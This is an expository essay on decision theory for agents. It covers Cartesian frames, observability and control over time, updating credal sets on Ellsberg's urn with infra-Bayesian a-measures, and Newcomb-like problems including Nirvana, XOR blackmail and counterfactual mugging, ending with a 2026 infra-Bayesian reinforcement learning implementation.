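| **1, then copy** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then opposite** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef sees Zoe's digit, the second, before he chooses the third. But the second digit isn't observable in this frame, because observability requires that Yosef can condition any choice on it, including his choice of the first digit. If he tried to start with 1 when the second digit is 0 and with 0 when it is 1, and Zoe copied his first digit, no number would fit both their policies.

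Now externalise the first digit. Yosef's options fall into two groups of four, and a plan picks one option from each group, so he has 4 × 4 = 16 plans. There are eight pairs of a first digit and a strategy for Zoe, but many of their columns are duplicates. They collapse to four columns, one for each way the number can begin:

| number begins | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **possible numbers** | 000 or 001 | 010 or 011 | 100 or 101 | 110 or 111 |

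The sixteen plans cover every way of making the third digit depend on the first two. Yosef can now observe the second digit. He no longer chooses the first digit, but he has more options because each plan needs instructions for both possible first digits. In the original frame, two plans that differed only in their instructions for the first digit he didn't choose were the same option.

Garrabrant uses this to define what an agent can observe *after* a given time. He represents a time by grouping worlds that agree on everything up to then. A property is observable after that time if it is observable once we externalise those earlier facts. Later times split the groups further, until each world has its own group. The agent therefore becomes able to tell more worlds apart as time passes, which Garrabrant contrasts with a view in which the passage of time eliminates worlds.

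Externalising doesn't by itself give the agent information. Externalising the weather in C₁ changes nothing, because the agent's choice of option doesn't affect the weather. All its options therefore form a single group, and it still can't see the rain. Yosef can observe the second digit later only because his original options already included rules for responding to it.

### Control shrinks as observation grows

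Garrabrant proves that as time passes in this sense, an agent never gains a controllable property and never loses an observable one. Of the 256 properties of Yosef's number, he has the following (the counts follow from the definitions and aren't in Garrabrant's work):

| | ensurable | controllable | observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **at the start** | 207 | 162 | 2 |
| **after the first digit** | 81 | 16 | 16 |
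| **after the second digit** | 81 | 16 | 16 |
| **after the third digit** | 1 | 0 | 256 |

After the first digit, a controllable property must contain exactly one of the two numbers that each beginning allows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such properties. Zoe's move doesn't change the counts because Yosef's plans already cover every digit she might choose. After the third digit, he can no longer influence the outcome, like the agent of C₄.

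The result about control holds because the later Yosef and the earlier Yosef form a team. If one member can ensure a property whatever the teammates do, the team can ensure it too, so the later Yosef controls nothing that the earlier one didn't.

If the agent could observe S from the start, it can still observe S after the externalising. Let q₀ and q₁ be any two plans that the later agent has. For each group b, the original agent had an option that copies q₀(b) when S holds and q₁(b) when it doesn't. In every environment, this option leads to the same world as q₀(b) or q₁(b), so it agrees with them about the past and also belongs to b. Choosing this option for every b gives the later agent a plan that follows q₀ when S holds and q₁ when it doesn't, which is what observing S requires. Garrabrant likens time to a ritual in which an agent sacrifices control of the world and receives the ability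 to condition on it.

A credal set adds a complication that Garrabrant's posts don't cover. Suppose Zoe copies Yosef's digit with probability at least 0.8 and otherwise reverses it. Once the first digit belongs to the environment, the credal set has to cover it too. The second digit is 1 with probability at least 0.8 if Yosef chose 1, and at most 0.2 if he chose 0. The later Yosef therefore needs to know both Zoe's credal set and what his earlier self chose to form his beliefs.

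### Splitting a frame and putting it back together

Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observability. One of them is the test that rain failed in C₁, which splits a frame by a property S and checks whether the product of the parts is equivalent to the original. We get one part by assuming that S is sure to hold and the other by assuming that it is sure not to. The test works because:

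1. If S is observable, no column is mixed, so every column survives in one of the two parts.
2. An option in the product is a pair (a₀, a₁). The agent uses a₀ in the columns inside S and a₁ in the others.
3. The original agent already had an option with the same row as this pair, namely the conditional policy "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁". The product therefore adds nothing except duplicates.

Conversely, if the product is equivalent to the original frame, every pair must match some original option, so the agent has every conditional policy. In Yosef's original frame, assuming a value for the second digit keeps only the column where Zoe chooses that value, so the split loses the two columns in which she copies or reverses.

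Under another of the eight definitions, S is observable if internalising it and then externalising it again leaves the frame unchanged. Internalising S lets the agent choose whether S holds and make its other choices depend on that one in any way it likes. Externalising S returns that choice to the environment, but the agent's other choices can still depend on it. Starting from either C₁ or C₂, internalising the weather gives C₅, and externalising it again gives C₂. The process therefore changes C₁ but not C₂, which agrees with the earlier finding that rain is observable only in C₂.

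We can also describe C₂ as a team of two, one of whom decides about the umbrella in the rain and the other in the sun. Each member is *powerless outside* its own kind of weather, meaning that its choices make no difference there. The frame of the member in charge of rainy days is:

| | rain | sun, with umbrella | sun, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carry in the rain** | ur | us | ns |
| **don't carry in the rain** | nr | us | ns |

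If we had assumed rain, only the left-hand column would remain. Garrabrant calls the split by assumption *updateful*, because each part treats the worlds outside its observation as if they didn't exist. The division into a team is *updateless*, because its members still consider those worlds, although they know they can't affect them.

When observation is exact, the two descriptions are equivalent. Garrabrant prefers the updateless one because it extends better to approximate observation, where an agent has a small effect on worlds in which it doesn't make the observation. With a credal set on the columns, the choice between the two descriptions can matter even when observation is exact.

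### The urn

The standard example in economics comes from Daniel Ellsberg. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent bets on red or on black. In the version that follows, either bet pays 1 if the ball is yellow.

| | red | black | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **bet on red** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **bet on black** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

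If the worlds record the colour and the payoff, this is a Cartesian frame with credal columns. Red has probability 1/3, black has probability x for some x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − x. Yellow wins either bet, so a bet on black wins with probability x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 whatever x is. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

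Before it places the bet, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The natural way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set separately, which economists call full Bayesian updating. This divides the probabilities of red and black by their total, 1/3 + x. Three of the distributions show what happens:

| probability of black, x | plan to bet on red | plan to bet on black | red after "not yellow" | black after "not yellow" |
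|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| **1/3** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **2/3** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **lowest value** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The agent now prefers red after learning that the ball isn't yellow. But it had already planned for this case, because the bet only mattered if the ball wasn't yellow.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) defines *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that a plan that was best in advance is still best when the situation it was made for arises. The plan only has to be at least as good as alternatives that give the same results in the cases the agent has ruled out. An agent that updates every distribution separately violates this requirement.

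The violation makes information harmful. Betting on black without hearing anything guarantees 2/3, while an agent that will hear "not yellow" and then bet on red can guarantee only 1/3. An agent that foresees this would give up almost 1/3 to avoid the news. It could also commit in advance, in Garrabrant's sense, by deleting the row for red. This would double its guarantee, although deleting an option can never improve the guarantee of an agent that sticks to its best plan.

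The agent also switches bets when extreme proportions are ruled out. Hanany and Klibanoff use a narrower credal set which, translated into the colours used here, puts the probability of black between 1/4 and 5/12. In advance, the bet on black is again better, worth 2/3 against 7/12 for the bet on red. After "not yellow", the bet on red is worth 4/9 and the bet on black 3/7, so the agent switches to red.

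### Why the remaining cases are not enough

No rule for updating the probabilities of red and black can preserve the agent's plans if it uses only the cases that remain possible. Changing the payment for yellow from 1 to 0 shows why. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees 0, so the agent plans to bet on red.

Once we cross out yellow, the two problems are identical, with the same balls still possible and the same payoffs for each bet. An agent that looks only at what is left must make the same choice in both, so it will abandon its plan in at least one of them unless it ends up indifferent between the bets.

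Treating red and black as equally likely after "not yellow" isn't a general solution. It lets an agent keep both plans by giving it no reason to switch, but Hanany and Klibanoff rule it out by adding a hedge. For this urn, the hedge could pay 0.6 if the ball is red or black and the usual amount if it is yellow. In advance, it guarantees 0.6 if yellow pays 1 and 0.2 if yellow pays 0, so the original plans are still best. But after "not yellow", an agent that considers red and black equally likely would abandon both plans for the hedge.

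Hanany and Klibanoff report a more general conflict, which others had shown in several settings. Under standard assumptions, an agent that satisfies dynamic consistency, *consequentialism* and *reduction* must maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. Consequentialism requires it to disregard the cases it has ruled out. Reduction requires it to care only about the outcome in each state, not the order in which it learns things. An agent that bets as Ellsberg described must therefore violate at least one of these conditions or assumptions. Hill (2020) argues that the standard formal definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better definition removes the conflict.

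### Keeping the value of the excluded case

Kosoy and Appel give up consequentialism. They represent the agent's beliefs after an observation as a set of *a-measures*. An a-measure is a pair (m, c), where m gives each remaining case a weight and c is a number that is at least 0. The weights don't have to add up to 1. To value an option under one a-measure, the agent multiplies the option's utility in each remaining case by that case's weight, adds up the results, and adds c. It then judges the option by its lowest value across the set.

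To update on an observation, the agent changes each distribution P in two steps:

1. It keeps the probabilities of the cases that remain possible, without rescaling them. These become the weights m.
2. It multiplies the probability of each excluded case by the utility its plan would have brought there, and adds up the results. The total becomes c.

In the urn, when yellow pays 1, this gives:

| probability of black, x | weight on red | weight on black | constant c | bet on red | bet on black |
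|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **1/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **2/3** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last two columns are the values of the original plans. Their lowest entries are 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent still bets on black.

This works in general because, for each distribution, an option's updated value equals the original expected utility of the plan "take this option if the observation occurs, and otherwise do what I had planned". The minimum over the set is then that plan's original lower expectation. If a different option had a higher value after the observation, a plan that included it would have had a higher value from the start. Kosoy and Appel also shift and rescale the values so that a guaranteed utility of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed utility of 1 has value 1, which doesn't change the options' ranking.

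A Bayesian can leave out both the constant and the original weights because, with only one distribution, dropping the constant subtracts the same number from every option's value, and rescaling the weights multiplies every value by the same number. With a set of distributions, these numbers can differ from one distribution to another. The distribution with x = 0 gave "not yellow" a probability of only 1/3, while the one with x = 2/3 gave it a probability of 1. Full Bayesian updating ignores this difference, and it also drops the 2/3 that the agent could have expected from yellow if x were 0.

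Garrabrant's two descriptions of observation make the same distinction, although neither he nor Kosoy and Appel draw this comparison. Whether the ball is yellow is observable in the urn frame, so we can split the frame by assumption and recombine the parts. But the part for "not yellow" has only two columns, and we can no longer calculate c from it. In the updateless description, the team member who acts when the ball isn't yellow keeps a column for yellow, in which it is powerless. Since that member can't change the column, it only needs to remember the column's probability times its utility for each distribution, which is the constant c.

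### Where the rule came from

Kosoy has said that the correct update rule is already in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who worked with an agent's preferences between acts instead of a-measures.

The 1993 approach fixes a result for the cases that have been ruled out and compares two acts as if both led to that result in those cases. If the fixed result is the one the agent's plan would have produced, the comparison is the same as with a-measures. Gilboa and Schmeidler were especially interested in fixing the best possible result. This suits a pessimist, who then always treats new information as the disappointing news that an excellent outcome is no longer possible.

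They also connected this pessimistic choice with *maximum likelihood* updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. For "not yellow", that leaves only the distribution with x = 2/3, so red has probability 1/3 and black 2/3. These equal the values from the a-measures because yellow paid the best possible amount. If yellow pays 0, an agent that updates by maximum likelihood still bets on black, although it had planned to bet on red.

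Kosoy's credit to the paper needs qualifying. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that the paper's "classical" rules for updating sets of distributions, which include maximum likelihood and full Bayesian updating, do not depend on the agent's plan or the options it had. They prove that such rules violate dynamic consistency.

Their own solution is to apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and to let the selection depend on the problem. One of their rules keeps as many distributions as consistency allows. When yellow pays 1, it keeps those in which black is at least as likely as red, so the bet on black is worth 1/2 and the bet on red 1/3. When yellow pays 0, it keeps those in which red is at least as likely as black. The choices under each approach are:

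| | yellow pays 1 | yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **plan before the draw** | black | red |
| **update every distribution** | red | red |
| **maximum likelihood** | black | black |
| **keep distributions that support the plan** | black | red |
| **a-measures** | black | red |

The two successful approaches differ in how much of the original ranking of plans they preserve. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the best plan stay best. They show that no rule that updates to a credal set over the remaining cases can always preserve the ranking of all plans that agree on the excluded cases. An agent that uses a-measures does preserve that ranking, because each option keeps the value of the plan it belongs to. This is a good reason for Kosoy and Appel to use infradistributions more general than credal sets.

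### Restricting the credal set

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept full Bayesian updating and restricted the credal sets instead. As Hanany and Klibanoff explain, Epstein and Schneider's agent has a fixed schedule of what it will learn and when, and its credal set must be *rectangular* with respect to that schedule. For a single observation E, this means that we can take any three distributions q₁, q₂ and q₃ from the set and find another distribution in it that combines:

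- the probabilities of q₁ given that E occurs;
- the probabilities of q₂ given that E doesn't occur;
- the probability that q₃ gives to E itself.

In a rectangular set, the worst case after E doesn't depend on what would have happened if E had not occurred, so the agent can find the worst case for E and for not-E separately and then combine them. As long as every distribution gives E a positive probability, full Bayesian updating and a-measures give the same ranking of the options after E.

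If an agent sees a sequence of bits one at a time and knows only that every even-numbered bit is a fair coin flip, its credal set is rectangular. The odd-numbered bits can depend on earlier bits in any way, so any allowed continuation after a 0 can be combined with any allowed continuation after a 1. The agent can therefore update every distribution in the set without abandoning its plans.

The urn's credal set isn't rectangular. The distribution with x = 0 makes red certain once yellow is ruled out, and the one with x = 2/3 makes it certain that the ball isn't yellow. Combining them would make red certain from the start, but the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red. If we add all such combinations to the set, the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1. A bet on black then guarantees 0 and a bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so. It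 is consistent, but it has discarded the only precise fact it had about the urn and lost a guarantee of 2/3 as a result.

Epstein and Schneider's approach suits problems in which the agent's ignorance divides along the same lines as its observations. The urn problem doesn't meet this condition, because the agent knows the combined total of black and yellow balls, while the observation separates the two colors.

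### The price of consistency

To keep its plans with a-measures, an agent has to let payoffs it can no longer receive affect what it does. Suppose yellow pays some amount y between 0 and 1. Black and yellow share a probability of 2/3, and in the worst case all of it goes to whichever of the two pays less. If an option pays r on red and k on black, its value is therefore

r/3 + (2/3) · min(k, y),

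both before the draw and after "not yellow". A bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 2y/3, so the agent bets on black only if y is more than 1/2. It must remember what yellow would have paid, even though it knows that the ball isn't yellow.

Plans matter in the same way. Suppose the payment for yellow comes from a ticket that the agent could buy before the draw. Two agents with the same evidence, credal set and available bets could choose differently because one of them holds a ticket that has become worthless.

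This can be defended, although it looks like the sunk cost fallacy, because the ticket and the bet on black hedge each other. Over 900 draws from such urns, an agent that holds the ticket and always bets on black when the ball isn't yellow can expect to win about 600 times, whatever the proportion of black balls. An agent that bets on red in those cases might win only about 300 times.

A critic can reply that the agent faces only one draw, and that the part of the hedge involving yellow has already failed. For all the agent knows, the urn contains no black balls, in which case a bet on black is certain to lose. The disagreement is about whether the agent should judge its choice from its current standpoint or from the one it had when it made the plan. The earlier standpoint seems right for a designer who wants a guarantee about the agent's behaviour as a whole, because the guarantee covers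 every case the agent might face. It is less obvious that the agent has to agree after the draw.

The constant c also mixes beliefs with preferences. Someone with different goals can use a Bayesian's updated probabilities without knowing what the Bayesian wanted, but an updated set of a-measures is useful only to an agent that values the excluded cases the same way. If the agent later finds that it misjudged the value of yellow, it has to go back to the original credal set to correct c.

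An agent could avoid these difficulties by never updating, instead choosing a complete policy at the start and looking up what to do after each observation. A-measures would then only be a way to work out the rest of the policy when needed. Kosoy has doubted that the update rule is necessary for the theory's learning guarantees, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

Garrabrant has described Cartesian frames as a very updateless ontology, because a frame keeps columns for worlds that never occur and the agent's options specify what it would do in them. He meant this partly as a warning, since he doubts that such an ontology can handle logical uncertainty. In the urn example, yellow could have been drawn, so it makes sense to ask what the agent would have received. But suppose an agent bets on whether 8,051 is prime and then finds that 83 divides it. To update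 with a-measures, the agent would have to keep the value of its plan in the case where 8,051 is prime. That case was never possible, and neither theory explains how to work out what would have happened in it.

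## What if the environment can predict the agent?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor, Omega, has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) makes the predictor 99% accurate and adds that the boxes were sealed before the agent came in, so the choice can't change what is in them. We first assume that Omega is never wrong.

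### Two frames for the same boxes

Garrabrant and colleagues use this problem to introduce decision matrices, with the contents of the opaque box as the columns. They leave out the payoffs and the question of what to choose. If utility is the amount of money the agent gets, the frame is:

| | opaque box full | opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **take one box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **take both** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

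Suppose the agent knows nothing about the contents, so its credal set contains every distribution over the two columns. The worst case for either option is an empty box, where taking both boxes is worth 1,000 and taking one is worth 0, so an agent following the maximin rule takes both. Knowing more about the contents wouldn't change this, because taking both pays 1,000 more in each column and is therefore best under any credal set.

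We could instead use a single column, in which the prediction is right:

| | the prediction is right |
|---|---|
| **take one box** | 1,000,000 |
| **take both** | 1,000 |

Now the maximin rule takes one box, as would any rule that prefers more money to less.

In both frames, the columns alone determined the answer, and the credal set and the rule of choice made no difference. The frames differ on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Someone who took one box and found the million would have left with 1,001,000 by taking both in the first frame, but with 1,000 in the second. No morphism exists between the frames in either direction, so neither is a refinement of the other in Garrabrant's theory.

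We can try to avoid the choice by including every way in which the contents might depend on what the agent does:

| | always full | always empty | prediction right | prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **take one box** | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **take both** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

But this only turns the disagreement into one about which credal set to use. Someone who thinks the contents can't depend on the choice gives the last two columns probability zero, while someone who trusts the predictor puts all the probability on "prediction right". Complete ignorance favors taking both boxes, because if the credal set contains every distribution over the four columns, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000.

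### Where does the prediction belong?

Past results can't settle which columns are right. Suppose a thousand people have played, and everyone who took one box found the million while everyone who took both found only the 1,000. This record seems to strongly support the single column, but a defender of taking both boxes can reply that it shows only which people find full boxes, not what any of them would have found by choosing differently.

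How Omega makes its predictions is more informative. Suppose it runs an exact copy of the agent's program and fills the box if the copy takes one box. If we treat the copy and the original as a team, the team has four options and a single environment:

| copy's choice, then original's | result |
|---|---|
| **one, one** | 1,000,000 |
| **one, both** | 1,001,000 |
| **both, one** | 0 |
| **both, both** | 1,000 |

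We can get either of the earlier frames from this one. If we move the copy into the environment, we get the frame with the box contents as columns. If we keep the copy in the agent and delete the two rows in which identical programs choose differently, we get the frame with one column. In Garrabrant's terms, the agent of the first frame is a multiplicative subagent of the team, and the agent of the second is an additive subagent.

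This argument supports the single column when Omega runs the agent's program, especially if we read options as Garrabrant does, as ways the agent can choose to be. An agent can't choose to be a program that takes both boxes while its copy takes one. The argument is weaker if Omega relies on an outward sign, such as the agent's age, because then there is no copy for the agent to include.

Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action only by what it causes, so it treats the prediction as part of the environment and takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, the agent evaluates an action by what it should expect given that it takes that action, so it takes one box. A Cartesian frame can represent either view, but its definition assumes that the agent is formally separate from its environment and doesn't specify where to separate them.

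### Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel keep the prediction in the environment and change the value of being mispredicted. If the agent does something that Omega predicted it wouldn't do, it receives an unlimited reward, which they call *Nirvana*. In the frame with the box contents as columns, this changes two entries:

| | Omega predicted one box (full) | Omega predicted both (empty) | lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
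| **take one box** | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| **take both** | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent following the maximin rule now takes one box. The rule compares only worst cases, so possible good luck doesn't affect the choice, just as it didn't when a meteor might have brought bliss. The worst case in each row is the cell where the prediction is right, since the other cell contains Nirvana. The Nirvana reward needn't be unlimited in this example, because anything above 1,000 leads to the same choice.

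*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* makes this into a general procedure for problems with a perfect predictor. The hidden state of the world contains a policy, which is Omega's prediction, and the observations so far. The agent starts with complete Knightian uncertainty about which policy the state contains. After each action, one of three things happens:

1. If the action agrees with the policy in the state, the problem's own probabilities determine the next observation.
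2. If it disagrees, the result is a logical contradiction and nothing follows.
3. If the episode is over, the next one begins, again with complete uncertainty about the policy.

The probabilities of what follows can therefore add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of a contradiction. The post measures losses between 0 and 1, and the missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome, which is a bounded version of Nirvana.

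An imperfect predictor needs a different treatment because its mistakes are real outcomes, not contradictions. If Omega reads the agent's policy correctly but fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Nirvana still applies when Omega misreads the policy, but not when it fills the box wrongly.

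### Is the device principled?

The two new ∞ entries make more sense as marks for impossible cells than as utilities. Taken literally, they give unlimited utility to an agent that takes one box and finds it empty, which is absurd because that agent gets nothing. The definition of a Cartesian frame requires a world in every cell, so there is no other way to show in the frame that a pairing can't occur.

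On this reading, Nirvana gives the same values as the single column because it also assumes that Omega is never wrong, and it doesn't justify that assumption. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work objected that an agent using Nirvana is just an evidential agent that gives Omega's errors probability zero. The reply was that the two agents agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about other problems.

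Appel later gave a better reason for the device. Suppose an agent has beliefs about the whole world, including its own action, and wants to evaluate a particular action. It can update on taking that action, which rules out the cases where it does something else. When the agent updates on an observation, the infra-Bayesian rule assigns the excluded cases the utility that the agent's plan would have produced in them. When the agent updates on its own action, Appel instead assigns the excluded cases the highest possible utility. Nirvana then follows from the update and doesn't have to be added separately.

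Using zero would be worse. Suppose one distribution gives an action probability 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. If excluded cases count as 0, the first distribution can contribute at most 0.2 to the action's value, so it tends to determine the worst case even though it makes the action unlikely. If excluded cases count as 1, the first distribution contributes at least 0.8, and the second usually determines the worst case.

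Appel tests the rule on a standard objection to evidential decision theory. An agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. Cosmic rays may strike, reversing its choice and damaging it so badly that the outcome is worth 0. An evidential agent that is nearly certain it will go left reasons that, if it went right, the rays would probably be the reason. It therefore goes left, which confirms its belief. With excluded cases counted as 1, Appel's agent gets these values:

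| What the agent believes | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **it will almost certainly go left, and go right only if rays strike** | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| **it may do either, but going right brings the rays** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **it may intend either, and rays reverse its choice once in a thousand times** | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

The first row uses a single distribution, and the others use two, one for each choice or intention. In the last two rows the agent chooses sensibly. In the first, it goes right because it was so sure that it would not go right. Appel recognizes the danger in this, since being confident that it would never launch nuclear weapons shouldn't lead an agent to launch them. He proposes giving the agent Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, so that for each action, at least one distribution makes that action likely. The agent then uses that distribution to assess the action's consequences.

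The remedy works, but someone has to supply, for each action, a distribution over the outcomes it would lead to. A frame requires much the same information in its cells.

The example also gives a reason to bound the reward. Both options in the first and last rows leave some probability on the excluded cases. If Nirvana were worth ∞, both options would therefore be worth ∞, and the agent could not rank them.

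### Letters, muggers and other predictors

The disagreement with evidential decision theory appears when an agent learns something before it acts. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner's response sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

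An owner whose policy is to pay gets a letter 99% of the time and loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets a letter only when there are termites and loses $10,000 on average. An evidential agent pays anyway, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but an agent that has already seen heads loses $100 by paying and gains nothing.

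*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* compares what the theories recommend:

| | causal | evidential | infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | take both | take one | take one |
| **XOR blackmail** | refuse | pay | refuse |
| **counterfactual mugging** | refuse | refuse | pay |

In each case, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best expected result, as judged in advance. These conclusions also hold when the agent faces the problem repeatedly. If a learning agent has the right model of Newcomb's problem among its hypotheses, it can achieve low regret only if it converges to taking one box.

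A Bayesian could get the same results with updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete policy in advance by its expected utility. When a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why not simply do that, the main reason given was realizability. An updateless Bayesian still needs exact hypotheses about the world, but the agent may be unable to model some things exactly, such as a predictor that can model the agent.

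### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

A belief function can let what happens depend on the agent's policy in any way. Appel distinguishes three kinds of belief function, which correspond to different accounts of how a choice affects the world.

A *causal* belief function describes environments that respond only to actions. Each possible state of the world is a rule that gives an observation after every sequence of actions, and the agent is uncertain about which rule holds. A causal belief function can describe Newcomb's problem if the agent learns the contents only after choosing, because the agent's history is then the same as in an environment that pays 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both. Omega's filling the box earlier makes no difference, since "causal" here refers to the order of actions and observations in that history.

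In a *pseudocausal* belief function, each state is a *destiny*, a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. If the agent takes the actions in its destiny, the destiny happens. If it deviates, it reaches a contradiction and gets the maximum utility. The agent influences the world by making bad destinies inconsistent. This works for predictors when the agent has a high enough chance of exposing their mistakes, as in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

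Any belief function counts as *acausal*. Each of its states contains both a policy and a destiny, so the environment can respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

The condition for a belief function to be pseudocausal is that, in the worst case, the agent does at least as well when the environment mistakes its policy for another as when the environment predicts it correctly. Counterfactual mugging only just passes. If a contradiction is worth as much as the largest prize, 10,000, the values are:

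| | predictor expects payment | predictor expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **pay if asked** | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| **refuse if asked** | 10,000 | 0 |

If the predictor wrongly expects a paying agent to refuse, the agent gets nothing on tails, but on heads it pays and exposes the mistake. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, slightly more than the 4,950 from a correct prediction.

A transparent version of Newcomb's problem fails. The agent sees whether the second box is full before choosing, and Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. Compare it with always taking both:

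| | Omega expects one box if full | Omega expects both if full |
|---|---|---|
| **take one if full, both if empty** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| **always take both** | contradiction | 1,000 |

Both policies guarantee only 1,000, so a pseudocausal agent has no reason to prefer the better one. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent never acts on its policy for a full box. An acausal model includes the policy in the state, so the misprediction is a contradiction even if nothing reveals it. This makes the top right entry a contradiction too, and the better policy is then worth 1,000,000.

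The reverse problem causes no trouble. Here Omega leaves the box empty only when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. If Omega wrongly predicted this of an agent that would take only one, the agent would see the empty box and take one, proving Omega wrong. Such an agent therefore always finds the box full, and can then take both for 1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy.

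A little noise can also help in the failed case. Suppose Omega fills the box one time in a hundred regardless of its prediction. An agent that takes only that box when it is full can then expose a misprediction with probability 0.01. If a contradiction is worth N, this agent's expected payoff when mispredicted is 0.01N + 990, while always taking both boxes yields an expected 11,000 when Omega predicts it correctly. The better policy therefore wins for any N above 1,001,000, but N would have to be at least 99,901,000 for a misprediction not to lower this agent's expected payoff.

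Appel proves a general version of this trade-off. It allows a predictor to do more damage by misreading the agent if the agent is more likely to expose it, or if the reward for exposing it is larger relative to ordinary utilities. If a problem satisfies a weakened form of the pseudocausal condition and ordinary utilities are small enough, one can translate it from acausal to pseudocausal form without changing any policy's value. Going from pseudocausal to causal form is easier, since adding Nirvana to the environment as an ordinary state with the highest possible utility preserves every policy's value.

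### Being shown a proof of your own choice

Garrabrant raises a harder case, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose what to do. Its choice helps determine whether it received that proof.

Suppose the agent always sees a correct proof either that it will take one box or that it will take both. Omega fills the opaque box in the first case. The agent can ensure that it sees the one-box proof by always taking one box, and prevent this by always taking both. Which proof it sees is therefore controllable. Since no property is both controllable and observable, the agent can't observe which proof it sees in Garrabrant's sense, even though it reads the proof. The difficulty comes from the policy of doing the opposite of whatever was proved, because no correct proof exists for an agent with that policy.

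Nirvana handles this policy badly:

| | proof of one box (full) | proof of both (empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **always take one** | 1,000,000 | ∞ |
| **always take both** | ∞ | 1,000 |
| **do what the proof says** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| **do the opposite** | ∞ | ∞ |

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses to do the opposite, since this contradicts every column. But a contradiction in every column means that the frame has left something out, and gives the agent no reason to expect a reward. A real prover faced with such an agent would find no proof and would do something else, which the modeller has to specify.

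Garrabrant responds that the full proof can't be a "true input" to the agent. A proof short enough for the agent to understand must compress the agent's deliberation, so some of the proof's details depend on a decision the agent hasn't made yet. Although the proof comes first in ordinary time, he wants to say that the decision about what to do on seeing it comes first in *logical time*, an order based on which facts depend on which.

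Garrabrant left logical time as a direction for future work and did not define it. He thinks frames may help because, in a frame, something can be an input to a greater or lesser degree, as Zoe's digit was for Yosef's last digit but not for his first.

### A working infra-Bayesian agent

In 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented what it calls the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The program stores its beliefs as a finite set of a-measures, keeping only those that can determine a worst case. It compares a list of candidate policies, which may be random, and picks the one with the highest lower expectation.

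The paper studies this case because other people and systems often respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. For instance, human drivers may learn to predict how a self-driving car behaves. The paper cites James Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that in environments like Newcomb's problem, reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to policies that remain best once the predictor expects them. Taking one box isn't such a policy, because when the predictor expects it and fills the box, the agent would gain by taking both.

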